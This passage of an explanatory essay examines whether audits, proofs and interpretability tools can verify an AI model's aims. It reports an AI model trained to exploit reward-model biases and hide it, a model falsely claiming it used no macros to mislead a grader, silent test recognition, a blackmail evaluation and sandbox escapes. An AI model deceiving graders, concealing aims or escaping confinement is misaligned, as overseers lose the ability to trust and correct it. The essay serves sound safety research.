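With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the probability that a model has a hidden aim after a clean audit is about 0.6 per cent. The false alarm rate has little effect on these figures, but it matters a great deal when the audit finds something. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, 70 of the 115 models that trigger an alarm have a hidden aim, so an alarm raises the probability to 61 per cent.

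Reducing the chance of a hidden aim from 10 per cent to 3.4 per cent is valuable, and tests that the model could recognise would not have achieved it, however many were run. Whether 3.4 per cent is low enough depends on what the model will be used for. A hospital might accept that chance for software that books appointments, but probably not for a system that prescribes drugs to all its patients.

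A second audit would reduce the probability to about 1.1 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. But two teams using the same tools would tend to miss the same models. If the second team missed all 30 that the first team missed, its clean result would add almost no reassurance.

All these calculations depend on the detection rate, which is the hardest number to obtain. Researchers can estimate it by planting aims in copies of a model and counting how many the audit finds. If they plant 20 and the audit finds 14, their best estimate is 70 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. The probability of a hidden aim after a clean audit could then be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6 per cent, though planting more aims would narrow that range.

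Testing audits on planted aims wouldn't establish how often they detect aims that nobody planted. An aim that emerged gradually during training might take a different form inside the network from one that researchers added afterwards with a few thousand examples. To measure the detection rate directly, researchers would need a representative collection of models with real hidden aims, which they can't assemble without already having a reliable way to find such aims. A collection built from past discoveries would leave out the aims that every audit had missed, making audits look better than they are.

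Retraining can make the problem worse. If a developer adjusts a model every time it fails an audit and stops when it passes, the adjustments may remove the hidden aim, or only whatever the audit was detecting. Cryptographers have shown that access to all of a model's parameters may not reveal a behaviour that someone planted in it, so the detection rate for deliberately concealed aims could be very low.

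### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, that no general method of proof can remove any doubt left by tests and audits. The theorem is about properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

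No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever recommend a lethal dose. Suppose one could. Given any program and an input for it, we could write a new program that runs the old one on that input, discards its output, and then recommends a lethal dose. The new program recommends the dose if the old one eventually stops, and never does if the old one runs forever. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore also tell us whether the old one stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input.

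*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to hypothetical systems with abilities as general as a person's.

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program, which is much less than these titles may suggest. People can still prove things about particular programs. A program that prints "see a doctor" in response to every input never recommends a lethal dose, and the proof takes one line. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes returns "don't know". Melo and colleagues accept that engineers could build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned.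 They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture, which should also guarantee that the system always stops.

The argument also depends on programs that might run forever. A language model with a limit on the length of its input and output has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a model like Meditron, the immediate obstacle to proof is therefore the amount of work.

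### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a model works might reduce that work by letting people reason about many inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small networks. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters and was trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and establishes its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the networks.

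Gross and colleagues then found that the networks do the task by giving more weight to larger numbers and copying the number with the most weight. They proved that if a network of this kind gives the right answer for certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also give the right answer for the more complicated inputs related to them. Checking the simple inputs took about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

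Relying more heavily on the explanation reduced the work to about 2 million operations, but the proof could then guarantee only about 70 per cent accuracy. The networks were as accurate as before, but the guarantee was weaker because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation omits or simplifies.

The explanations in the previous section could be wrong without anyone noticing, but this method gives a valid guarantee even when the explanation is wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general approach. Researchers write a program, called a verifier, that uses a model's parameters and an explanation of the model to calculate a minimum for the model's accuracy. A bad explanation makes this minimum lower, but researchers design the verifier so that the model's actual accuracy is never below it.

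In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, the preprint of their study of the card-rearranging networks, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a verifier to compare the rival explanations. Their own explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, in a third of the time it took to try every input. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This gave them an objective reason to prefer their explanation, although more than half of the networks had no guarantee that strong.

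The hardest part of extending these proofs to larger models is that errors accumulate. An explanation of each layer will be slightly off, and the next layer may magnify the discrepancy. If K is the most that a layer can magnify an error, then

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer

Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the limit on the total error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, which is a thousand times the error from one layer. The actual errors might mostly cancel out, but we can't assume that in a proof unless we understand why they would. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow.

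Another bottleneck is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but finds features across many layers at once. The main experiments used a model that writes simple children's stories and has 33 million parameters, about 2,000 times fewer than the larger version of Apertus. The method gave meaningful guarantees for individual blocks of the network, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

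It may be easier to prove something about the explanation than about the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the readable networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a pathogen indicate the biological sense of "culture". Replacing a word with a synonym changes the strongest features to ones that indicate workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

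For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff define a region that contains the activations for many possible rewordings. They then prove a limit on how much any of the stand-in's output numbers can differ from the original's anywhere in that region. This is full verification because it states both the property and the range over which it holds. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the limit was modest in the early layers but grew too large in later ones for the features to mean much. By training a stand-in with the proof in mind, they reduced the limit at one layer by about 90 per cent.

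Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording. They attribute this partly to the language model itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases. Their tools also can't yet follow a set of rewordings through an entire language model, so they had to approximate the region covered by the rewordings separately at each layer.

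### Stating what to prove

Larger and faster verifiers would not be enough to prove that a system is benevolent. Gross and colleagues point out that their approach can cover any aspect of a model's performance that has a formal specification, meaning an exact mathematical statement of what counts as success. Such a specification is trivial to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

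A specification is much harder to write for medical advice. One rule might be that a model should never tell an adult to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day. The specification would have to cover every way of giving that advice, including "take eight of the 500 mg tablets, then two more at bedtime", and distinguish recommending the dose from warning against it. It would also have to require the model to be helpful, because a model that refused to discuss paracetamol at all would satisfy the rule.

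Benevolence is harder to verify than the dosing rule because it concerns the model's aims rather than its output. Some AI systems work from an explicit reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, which people can check directly, but nobody wrote one into Meditron's parameters. To prove from those parameters that the model is benevolent, someone would first have to define exactly which patterns of computation amount to aiming at a patient's good.

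## What audits of model internals have found

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue and conceal an aim, so that auditors could try to identify it. A team at Anthropic later used the same model to test a new way of reading activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and the method, and reports what the method revealed about a commercial model before its release.

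### A model with a planted aim

Marks and colleagues planted the aim in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Developers often train a language model by using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers, and then adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher. Reward models have biases, so a bad answer can get a high score. The planted aim was to do whatever the language model had learned that reward models favour.

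They did this in two stages. First they trained the model on texts that included fake documents about a fictitious research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were innocuous, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when answering users and to hide that it was doing so.

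An auditor who notices that the model puts chocolate in an omelette has found only a symptom. To succeed, the auditor must discover that the model has learned about known biases in reward models and is exploiting them.

In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent with access to a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. The agent succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the made-up documents and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Anyone auditing Meditron can search its training corpus directly, but outside auditors of commercial models usually don't have access to the training data.

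### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to work out what each feature means. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns activations into a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbalizer. The other becomes the reconstructor, after they cut it off at the layer whose activations they are examining.
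2. They record activations from that layer while the model reads a large number of text snippets. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Without this preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
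3. They take a new list of activations, h, and insert it into the verbalizer's instructions where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor reads the description and produces its own list of activations, R(z).
5. They calculate the error, ‖h − R(z)‖², and adjust both models to reduce it. The reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions, and the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

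The researchers repeat the last three steps many times. They measure how well the result works by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.3, the descriptions account for 70 per cent of the variation in the activations. This share was typically 30 to 40 per cent after the second step and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training. The variation that the descriptions leave out might include what an auditor is looking for.

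Nothing in the last three steps directly rewards a description for being true. The two models could have developed a private code in which a harmless sentence about gardening stood for something else. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

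Many of the descriptions contain falsehoods, though. One description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that the text didn't refer to. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the texts, but they have nothing comparable for checking a claim that the model intends to deceive.

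Researchers can test whether changing a description of a model's activations changes its behaviour. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a background instruction indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at a single token, the model became much more likely to give an odd number.

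This is good evidence that the description had captured something that affected the answer. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the instructions, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the publicly available version. In a similar experiment, they tried to change the word the model planned to use at the end of a rhyming couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse", and succeeded only about half the time.

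### Looking for the planted aim again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the planted aim. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general texts that didn't include the made-up documents. The natural language autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already absorbed some of those documents' content. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because that model had no knowledge of the original study. Across runs, they gave the agent different combinations of tools for questioning the model under investigation, reading its activations and searching its training data.

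In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that the answer included chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some of these descriptions referred to "known reward model biases". Agents with the descriptions could find the cause without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data.

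The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that reward models are biased.

A plain text search was also very effective. Agents that could search only the texts from the first stage of training found the made-up documents almost immediately by searching for terms like "reward model". They did better than agents with access to all of the training data, which mostly searched the second-stage texts because they expected to find the cause there. The descriptions didn't help the agents that had only the first-stage texts, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

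Success also depended on choosing the right layer of the network. The researchers read activations from just before the middle, because earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias there. When they tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown aim would not know which layer to choose.

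The researchers also changed the scoring in a way that favours the kind of evidence their own method produces. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using a rubric from the earlier study, to which the researchers had added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had good reason to add it, since the old rubric gave too little credit when agents found the cause that way. They also graded 22 reports by hand to check the new rubric.

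### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, before its release. Nobody had planted a hidden aim in this model.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but that didn't seem to be the cause. The descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some of the training data paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they found such data when they looked for it.

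In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, the model had calculated 491 before using the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis, which estimates how much each feature affects an output, confirmed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result. This supports the account of where the number came from, but the conclusion about planning rests mainly on the descriptions.

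In a more troubling example from a later audit, Claude Mythos Preview was told to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had used none. The model's written output did not explain this, but the descriptions of its internal activity referred to a presumed grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

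### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so in its output. They collected transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of abilities. From each transcript, they picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and generated a description of the activations at each token. A grading program checked the descriptions for references to a test, and one reference among the 50 was enough to count the transcript as showing recognition.

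By this measure, the model recognised a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test in its output.

One of the alignment evaluations tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer at a simulated company. The model learns that the engineer, Kyle, plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion that it was being tested. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." A developer who read only the transcript would have had no reason to doubt the result.

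The researchers could not observe directly whether the model recognised a test, so they varied how likely it was to do so. They made three comparisons:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, only two showed signs of recognition, and both of those were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They changed the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell as expected.
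- They rewrote the questions in 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results make it hard to dismiss the measure as noise, but the exact percentages are much less informative. Only two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, so the true rate in ordinary coding could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, and an evaluation with a rate only slightly above 5 per cent may be no different from real use. The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grading program wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, of the transcripts. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using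 the measure only to compare one evaluation with another.

A model can also represent a situation as a test without behaving differently because of it. This model might have refused to blackmail a real Kyle too. To find out whether recognising the test affected the result, researchers would need to change that recognition and see whether the behaviour changed.

The method also needs about 500 tokens to describe each list of activations, so describing every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The verbalizer is a language model that nobody fully understands, and it may infer things that the activations don't contain. The researchers are also unsure whether it could describe everything that matters. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, the model may be unable to put the trigger into words even if other methods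 can detect it.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how researchers became less optimistic in 2024 and 2025 about using sparse autoencoders to map all the concepts in a network. Different teams got different maps of the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

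Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025). It had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, and would instead choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and judge its progress by experiment.

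These results are discouraging for premise 1, which requires a true and complete account of a system. Sparse autoencoders, which came closest to offering a complete inventory of a model's concepts, often did worse at specific jobs than tools that weren't designed to provide one. But the results don't show that a complete account is impossible, because the problem may be with sparse autoencoders rather than the networks.

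*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as a sign of superposition, or overlapping concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. If this is correct, researchers could study a network's neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

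For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. A neuron can activate in a positive or negative direction, and Goodfire calls each direction a "pole". It estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considers this important work but rejects the more excited reactions, some of which treated interpretability as nearly solved. He notes that the 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the much lower earlier figures for language models.

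### Whether inspection can rule out deception

Examining a model's internals could, in theory, reveal deception that behavioural tests miss. A deceptive system can produce whatever text people want to see, but disguising the computation behind that text would presumably be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that figuring out what models are thinking "seems like a task of overriding importance."

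Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind team's announcement, used to believe that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. In 2025 he argued that it doesn't, at least for systems far more intelligent than people. He accepted that behavioural tests fall well short of that level of reliability, but thought that people held them to a stricter standard than they applied to interpretability.

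Nanda gave several reasons. Existing tools introduce errors, and researchers often misinterpret the features they find or explain only part of a model's behaviour. Researchers also have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they judge their explanations by imperfect substitutes. Models seem to contain many messy rules of thumb and special cases alongside tidier mechanisms. Nanda guessed that deception would be one of the tidier mechanisms but was not sure. To show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, researchers would also have to decide how much of the model they needed to understand, and he doubted that anyone could say whether 99 per cent or 99.99 per cent would be enough.

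One reply is that people who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, including any deceptive mechanism in it. But a critic of the proposal pointed out that explanations of even tiny parts of models had typically accounted for no more than 20 to 50 per cent of what those parts do. The part of the model that was kept might also include things that nobody had understood. For instance, a sparse autoencoder's features have exact numerical values as well as labels, and the values could contain information missing from the labels.

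Others thought Nanda was too generous to the alternatives. In research experiments, simply asking a model about its aims can be surprisingly effective. But companies work hard to make commercial models sound friendly, so what those models write about themselves may be less informative than their activations. This is a reason to give more weight to evidence from internals, even if it remains unreliable.

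Cammarata's findings would weaken Nanda's first reason, because some of the errors Nanda had in mind come from tools that approximate the network. They do less to answer his question about how to prove that something is absent. Even if every neuron had one clear job, a harmful plan could be made up entirely of neurons whose individual jobs are harmless.

Nanda still saw value in interpretability, because inspection can reduce the overall risk if it catches some of the problems that behavioural tests miss. He was more hopeful that it could show that a model is misaligned than that it could rule out misalignment. His pessimistic forecast was about research by people, and he said he could not predict what large numbers of AI systems might discover if they took over the work.

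### From full understanding to present problems

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had mainly been trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team still does some basic research.

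Researchers audit model internals partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were against their instructions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its activations may help them find out.

The other main reason concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble, but this works only if the important steps appear there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings suggest that developers will depend more on evidence from inside their models, though neither means that written reasoning has become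 useless. Meanwhile, two leading teams have turned away from trying to explain everything inside a model.

Developers already use evidence from model internals, alongside other evidence, when they assess a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations to be low. The company drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, tests by outside organisations and interpretability research.

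The tests of Mythos 5.2 show why Anthropic would want more than behavioural results. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a program, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspicion may not explain the improvement, since Claude Opus 5.5 expressed it less often and had almost the same escape rate, 3.3 per cent, but these figures alone can't settle the question.

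It is also unclear how the different kinds of evidence combine into a rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. But he complains that when a new model is slightly more capable than the last, Anthropic's decision about whether it has crossed a risk threshold is ultimately "a function of vibes." A reader can learn that interpretability contributed to the rating but cannot tell what finding would have changed it.

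### Problems that someone already suspected

In nearly all of these audits, researchers already had a reason to look for what they found. Marks and colleagues had planted the aim in their model. Anyone who read the answers in Russian could see the language, and the researchers had rigged the calculation tool. Because other models had already mentioned tests in their output, researchers measured whether a model recognized tests without saying so. The misleading line about macros comes closest to an unexpected discovery, although the program visibly broke its instructions.

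Activations helped to explain these problems, and the explanation of the Russian answers led to the discovery of the faulty training data. But none of the audits provides the detection rate needed to calculate how much a clean audit should reassure us. One planted aim in one small model is a poor basis for estimating that rate.

In the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, which allowed a partial check on a problem that nobody had planted. A method that detects unspoken suspicion should at least detect suspicion that the model has put into words. Yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspicion less often in the activations than in the written output. This was partly because a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short passage. But even when they examined the tokens right next to the passage where the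 model wrote that it suspected a test, the descriptions of the activations didn't mention it.

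## Inferring what a system aims at

The auditors who looked for the planted aim in the Claude Haiku variant could find out whether they were right because the people who planted it knew the answer. Premise 3 requires that an account of how an ordinary model works reveal what the model aims at, but nobody has a known answer to check against there.

### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even children, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant concludes that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so his honesty has no moral worth.

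Kant's standard is stricter than benevolence. He also denied moral worth to people who help others because they enjoy making them happy, though such people are benevolent in the ordinary sense, since they aim at someone else's good. The shopkeeper isn't benevolent, because he doesn't aim at his customers' good, even though they would pay the same price if he did.

Suppose developers trained a medical model by rewarding answers that doctors rated highly. Good advice usually gets good ratings, so the model learned to give good advice. The model is beneficial if patients do better because of that advice. To be benevolent, it would have to give the advice for the patients' sake. The training is equally compatible with a model that gives good advice for the ratings.

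A patient has a practical reason to care about the difference, because a model that aims at approval might agree with a doctor who is attached to the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep customers coming back has no reason to charge a fair price to a tourist who will never return. Customers would have nothing to fear from this motive if honesty were profitable in every possible situation, but nobody can promise them that.

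### Whether AI systems have aims

One view is that aims are real states inside a system. A system aims at an outcome if it represents that outcome internally and chooses actions because they lead to it. A traditional chess program is a clear example, because it contains a formula for scoring positions and picks the move that leads to the best score it can find.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we attribute aims by taking the "intentional stance". We treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. If these predictions are reliable, the thing has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thought mattered. Someone playing against a chess program can say that it wants to protect its queen without knowing whether any line of the code corresponds to that desire.

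Dennett's intentional stance is a tool for prediction. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts it with a "preference stance", which people take towards one another to find out what someone wants so that they can satisfy it. A hospital deciding how much to trust a model also needs more than good predictions about familiar cases. The hypotheses "it wants patients to recover" and "it wants doctors to approve" might predict the same advice on every ward that has used the model, but different actions if the model could order drugs itself.

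A sceptic could reply that present systems have no aims. A language model calculates scores for the next token, and saying that it wants something is a figure of speech, like saying that water wants to run downhill. On this view, Meditron has no benevolence to verify, and people should judge it by its effects. Lacking aims wouldn't make a model safe, though. The false line about macros that Claude Mythos Preview added to its program could mislead a reader whether or not anything inside the model counted as an intention.

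Premise 3 is false if the sceptic is right. If Dennett is right, looking inside a model helps only as far as it improves our predictions of its behaviour. The premise is most likely to be true if aims are real internal states, so we can assume that they are and ask how anyone would identify them.

### One behaviour, several aims

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a machine could work out what people want by observing what they do. The same mathematics applies to people trying to work out what a machine aims at.

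They describe an agent using three things. Its policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the agent values it. Its planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. So

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work backwards to p and R. Suppose that a medical model always warns patients about a dangerous combination of drugs when it could have stayed silent. At least three explanations fit:

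| Planner | Reward for warning | Reward for silence | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Warns |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Warns |
| Warns, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Warns |

In the top row, the model aims for patients to know about the danger. In the middle row, it aims to keep them ignorant but always chooses the action that serves that aim worst. In the bottom row, it has no aim. The bottom row generalises, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any aim.

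This problem is worse than the ones that evaluation awareness causes. Santos-Grueiro notes that observers generally can't identify an agent's objective from its behaviour, even when the agent doesn't react to being tested. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and assume an observer who knows the policy perfectly, including what the agent would do in untested situations. More tests can't help this observer, who can already predict all the results.

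Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change the agent's preferences. But if a machine confused R with −R, it would work against the person it was meant to serve. Drawing on an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the machine then follows, the person might have a reward function for which the loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

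The obvious response is that the middle row of the table is absurd and that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument is as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to reproduce it, since we can run the planner on the reward function. The shortest description of the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
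2. Given the policy, we can build an explanation with almost nothing added. One is a planner that simply follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward available.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
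4. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does the pair with both signs reversed, because the two reversals cancel out. Writing the reversed pair takes only a few more symbols.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones. To describe a person's planner, we would have to say exactly how strong each of their biases is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about which choices are rational, so we would have to settle questions that the behaviour leaves open.

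A good objection to the conjecture is that similar reasoning would undermine physics. Someone could always replace the laws of nature with the single law that everything happens as it does. We don't take that seriously, because the single law would need a full list of events, which would be far longer than the laws of nature, and the best way to shorten the list is to generate it from those laws. Similarly, a person's real desires and biases, however complicated, might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann haven't shown otherwise.

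Even if the objection succeeds, the reversed pair is only a few symbols longer, and the exact number depends on the programming language. That difference is a poor basis for deciding whether a system wishes people well or ill. In practice we reject the reversed pair because we assume that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want.

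The assumption rules out the perfectly perverse planner but is less useful for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the medical model fails to warn a patient about a dangerous drug combination. It may aim at the patient's safety but not recognise one of the brand names, or it may aim at the doctor's approval and leave out a warning the doctor wouldn't welcome. Assuming that the model is fairly competent doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

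### What the internals add

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which looking inside an agent reveals what it wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice must either fold (give up the hand) or call (match his bet and compare cards), and she calls.

Perhaps Alice wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She calls in both cases, though in the first she is trying to win the hand and in the second she is trying to lose it. If we could read the program she follows, we would know which aim she has. If she wants the money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance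 is above 0.5. If she wants Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below 0.5.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. If we renamed the second program's "chance of winning" to "chance of losing", the arithmetic would stay the same, but the program would appear to call whenever Alice was unlikely to lose, as someone who wanted the money would. To find out which name is right, we could run the program with a nervous Bob, who probably has a weak hand, and see whether the number goes up.

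A neural network's variables have no names, but researchers can run the same kind of check on it. In the experiment with even numbers, turning the reward into a penalty in the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed which numbers the model favoured. This is evidence against the explanation that the model ignores rewards, at least for that request.

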